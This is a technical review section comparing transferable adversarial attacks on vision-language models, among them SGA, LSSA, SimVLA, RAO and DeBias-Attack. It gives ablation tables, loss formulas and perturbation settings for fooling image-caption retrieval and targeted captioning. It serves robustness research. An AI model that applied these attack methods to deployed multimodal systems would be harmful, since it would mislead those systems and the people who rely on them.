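Most retrieval attacks also replace one word of the caption, which makes the image techniques harder to judge. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models*, Liu, Zhou and He (2025) used ALBEF as the surrogate and a CLIP model with a vision transformer as the victim, with ε = 2/255. A plain attack on only the image succeeded on 9.0% of image-to-caption searches, while replacing one caption word without changing the image succeeded on 29.3%. SGA, an established attack that changes both, reached 33.3%.

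The new word can also change the caption's meaning. According to *On Success and Simplicity: A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), earlier attacks limited how many words were replaced but not how much the meaning changed. If "dog" becomes "cat" in the caption of a dog photo, a model is right to reject the match.

### Momentum and shuffling, measured separately

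Liu, Zhou and He's attack, LSSA, adds shuffling, momentum and sampling to a two-step version of SGA. At each step, it makes 20 copies of the picture, picks one block a quarter of the picture's size in each, and shuffles the block's four pieces. It averages the gradients of these copies and adds the result to a momentum sum. It chooses the new word in the caption by its distance from both the original picture and noisy copies of the adversarial one, which the researchers call sampling.

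Their ablation on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, adds these parts one by one. The surrogate is ALBEF and the victim is TCL.

| Attack | Surrogate, picture to caption (%) | Victim, picture to caption (%) | Victim, caption to picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 97.2 | 44.7 | 55.6 |
| Two-step SGA | 96.1 | 45.4 | 56.9 |
| with sampling | 97.8 | 48.2 | 58.5 |
| with shuffling | 98.1 | 52.8 | 61.1 |
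| with both | 99.1 | 56.2 | 64.5 |
| with both and momentum | 97.3 | 59.4 | 65.6 |

Shuffling alone adds 7.4 points in one direction of search and 4.2 in the other. Sampling adds 2.7 and 1.6. Liu, Zhou and He report larger gains because they compare with full SGA. Momentum, added last, adds another 3.3 and 1.1 points, but it lowers success on the surrogate by 1.8 and 1.3 points, and by almost four on the top-ten measure. A decay factor of 1 worked best, as with image classifiers.

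This is a clean test of momentum, though on a single pairing. The test of shuffling is less clean because the extra copies need extra gradients. Sampling affects only the choice of word, so it is not input averaging in the sense used so far. One noisy copy also worked as well as 20 on TCL, so the gain there probably comes from considering the adversarial picture at all.

Shuffling the whole picture worked less well than shuffling one block. Its success rate on TCL was 48.3%, compared with 56.2% for shuffling one block, and it lowered success on the surrogate from 96.5% to 92.0%. Liu, Zhou and He attribute this to caption matching, which they say depends more on where things are in the picture than classification does. If so, the block-shuffling attacks that do well on classifiers may need milder settings on vision-language models.

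The image techniques help much less under the very small perturbation limit than they can under a larger one. On the CLIP vision transformer, LSSA beat SGA by 3 points at ε = 2/255 and by 17 points at 8/255.

### Aligning several layers

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, tested targeted attacks that change only the picture. A text-to-image model first draws pictures of the target description, and the attack keeps the five whose embeddings best match the text. It then moves the adversarial picture's features towards a weighted average of theirs at three layers:

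L_feat = Σₗ [ a · D(cₗ, ĉₗ) + b · D(pₗ, p̂ₗ) ].

D is 1 minus the cosine similarity, cₗ is the layer's summary of the whole picture, pₗ is the average of that layer's patch features, and the hats mark the target values. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a feature vector, so a layer cannot dominate the loss just because its features are large, as it can in TAP.

The ablation started from an attack that matched only the target text. The table gives the share of answers that another language model classified as matching the target description. All attacks used ε = 8/255 and 100 steps.

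| Terms in the loss | UniDiffuser (%) | BLIP-2 (%) | LLaVA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| target text | 48.2 | 70.6 | 27.6 |
| text and generated pictures, final layer | 83.2 | 83.3 | 66.1 |
| text and generated pictures, three inner layers | 84.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| text and generated pictures, inner and final layers | 88.8 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| all of these, plus text matching at inner layers | 89.4 | 94.7 | 96.4 |

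Comparing the second and fourth rows is the fairer way to measure the value of the inner layers, because both rows use the generated pictures. The inner layers add 6, 12 and 30 points in that comparison. Comparing the inner-layer term with text alone would overstate the layers' value, because the term also brings in the pictures. Matching the text at inner layers as well changes the result by a point or less.

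Wang, Luo and colleagues also compared sets of layers. On UniDiffuser, using several layers consistently worked better than using one, and blocks 7, 9 and 11 of the surrogate's twelve worked best. For untargeted attacks on classifiers, He and colleagues found no such advantage, so using several layers may matter mainly for targeted attacks.

These success rates probably depend on how closely the surrogates resemble the victims' encoders. UniDiffuser's encoder is a CLIP ViT-B/32, the same type as the base surrogate, and the larger surrogates match the sizes of the encoders in BLIP-2 and LLaVA. On three commercial models with undisclosed encoders, the attack produced the target description in only 3% to 20% of cases at the same ε, even with three surrogates.

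A close match between the surrogate's and victim's encoders may also explain why strong image transformations did badly. Wang, Luo and colleagues adapted OPS, the best input transformation in the classifier benchmark, to the embedding loss. On BLIP-2, it produced the target description for 34.8% of images, against 70.6% for plain text matching, and took 26 times as long. On LLaVA-NeXT, OPS did better, reaching 14.9% against 4.1% for plain text matching. If the surrogate and victim share an encoder design, overfitting to the surrogate does little harm to transfer, and varying the input may mainly weaken the attack.

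### Do elaborate attacks beat simple ones?

Many retrieval attacks follow SGA's three steps: change the caption, change the picture based on the new caption, then change the caption again. Ren, Zhao and colleagues argue that this sequence is needlessly complicated, in a paper that borrows its title from the 2020 paper on simple targeted attacks. Their attack, SimVLA, drops the last step. It uses the picture to decide which word matters most, and ignores the word least related to the picture when computing the perturbation.

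The table shows picture-to-caption attack success with ALBEF as the surrogate and the CLIP vision transformer as the victim. DRA and SA-AET are more elaborate successors to SGA.

| Attack | ε = 2/255 (%) | ε = 8/255 (%) | ε = 16/255 (%) | Running time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.4 | 42.9 | 47.0 | 3,213 |
| DRA | 36.7 | 44.8 | 57.1 | 6,238 |
| SA-AET | 37.8 | 55.2 | 71.3 | 8,040 |
| SimVLA | 52.5 | 63.3 | 72.2 | 2,873 |

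SimVLA is faster than all three and leads clearly at the smallest limit, but at ε = 16/255 it leads SA-AET by only one point. Most of its advantage comes from the text. Choosing the word without using the image lowered its score from 52.5% to 41.6%, while replacing its image optimiser with a plain one lowered it only to 50.7%. That optimiser combines momentum, averaging over noisy neighbours and a step inspired by flatness, so the test does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

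Dropping the third step raised success by 2.9 points for SGA and 0.9 for DRA but lowered it by 0.3 for SA-AET, averaged over the twelve retrieval measures that Ren, Zhao and colleagues report. The third step seems to make SGA overfit to the surrogate, because it pushed image and caption further apart on that model, yet fewer examples fooled the victim.

They also asked large vision-language models whether the altered captions matched the altered pictures. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the older SGA scored 66.6%, DRA 51.1% and SimVLA 70.6%. But they counted every answer of "mismatch" as a success, even if the replaced word had made the caption wrong, so these scores don't measure how often the perturbation misled the model.

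Newer attacks that are no simpler than SimVLA have since outperformed it. With ALBEF as the surrogate, *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages across three victim models of 62.0% for SimVLA, 65.0% for HQA-VLAttack and 71.1% for its own attack, RAO. A more complex attack can work better, but adding steps does not in itself improve an attack.

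### Newer accounts of overfitting

Shen and colleagues blame overfitting on too narrow a search. RAO keeps the gradients from earlier steps and mixes them with random weights to produce ten candidate directions. It discards candidates that do no better than the unaltered image, computes a new gradient at each remaining one, and adds up the resulting sign steps. The method resembles both momentum and input averaging because it uses past gradients to choose where to sample.

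With a CLIP vision transformer as the surrogate and TCL as the victim, RAO's image attack alone succeeded on 13.9% of picture-to-caption retrievals. Removing the search over directions lowered this to 11.6%, and also removing the image transformations lowered it to 5.3%. The transformations contributed more than the search, even though the search computes up to ten extra gradients per step. The text attack alone succeeded on 20.1% of retrievals, and the image and text attacks together succeeded on 33.8%.

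In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) look for the part of the gradient that comes from the surrogate rather than the picture. They computed perturbations on random noise and on the average of all pictures in a dataset, neither of which shows a recognisable object. When added to real pictures, these perturbations still fooled the CLIP surrogate but transferred poorly to ALBEF and TCL. The surrogate's gradients on the noise and the average picture were also less aligned with the gradients of ALBEF and TCL than its gradients on real pictures were.

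Their attack, DeBias-Attack, uses a perturbation of this kind to obtain a reference gradient r, and partly removes that direction from the main gradient g:

d = g − β · c · r, where c = max(g · r, 0) / ‖r‖².

With g = (3, 1), r = (2, 2) and β = 0.9, c = 1 and d = (1.2, −0.8), so the correction reverses the sign of the second component. The attack adds d to the current gradient before taking the sign step.

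With ALBEF as the surrogate and ε = 8/255, raising β from 0 to 0.9 increased picture-to-caption success from 56.9% to 70.1% on the CLIP vision transformer and from 59.3% to 70.9% on a convolutional CLIP. On TCL, which is built more like ALBEF, success fell from 93.3% to 91.9%. One would expect this pattern if the correction removes something that related models share. The size of the gain is less certain, because β = 1 gave only 63.9% on the CLIP vision transformer, and Yu and colleagues report the best setting on the same victims they use for their main results.

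Attacks may also overfit because models rely on different parts of an image. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to the image encoder CLIP ViT-L with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA when it generated an answer. The overlap, measured as shared patches divided by all patches in either set, was 0.112, while two random selections would give about 0.111. Patches chosen for their relevance to a written description of the image had a higher overlap with LLaVA's, 0.223. An attack guided only by the encoder's attention may therefore disturb parts of the image that the full model hardly uses.

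### Which techniques have had a controlled test?

The six studies include one direct test of momentum on vision-language models (LSSA's ablation), two of input transformations (in LSSA and RAO), and one of multi-layer alignment (in SGHA-Attack). The tests of input transformations and multi-layer alignment did not match the amount of computation. None of the studies tests feature blending. SGHA-Attack averages the features of several pictures, but only to set a target. It does not mix the adversarial picture's own features as they pass through the surrogate.

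Results from classifiers may be a poor guide to how well blending would work here. ILPD helps partly by countering the change in the cross-entropy gradient's direction once the surrogate is fooled. The cosine loss's gradient changes direction much less, staying within 30 degrees of the line along the caption's embedding as the cosine falls from 0.5 to −0.1. Blending could still help by keeping the encoder's inner layers closer to their state on the original picture, but any remaining benefit would have to come mainly from that. Running ILPD on a CLIP encoder would test this.
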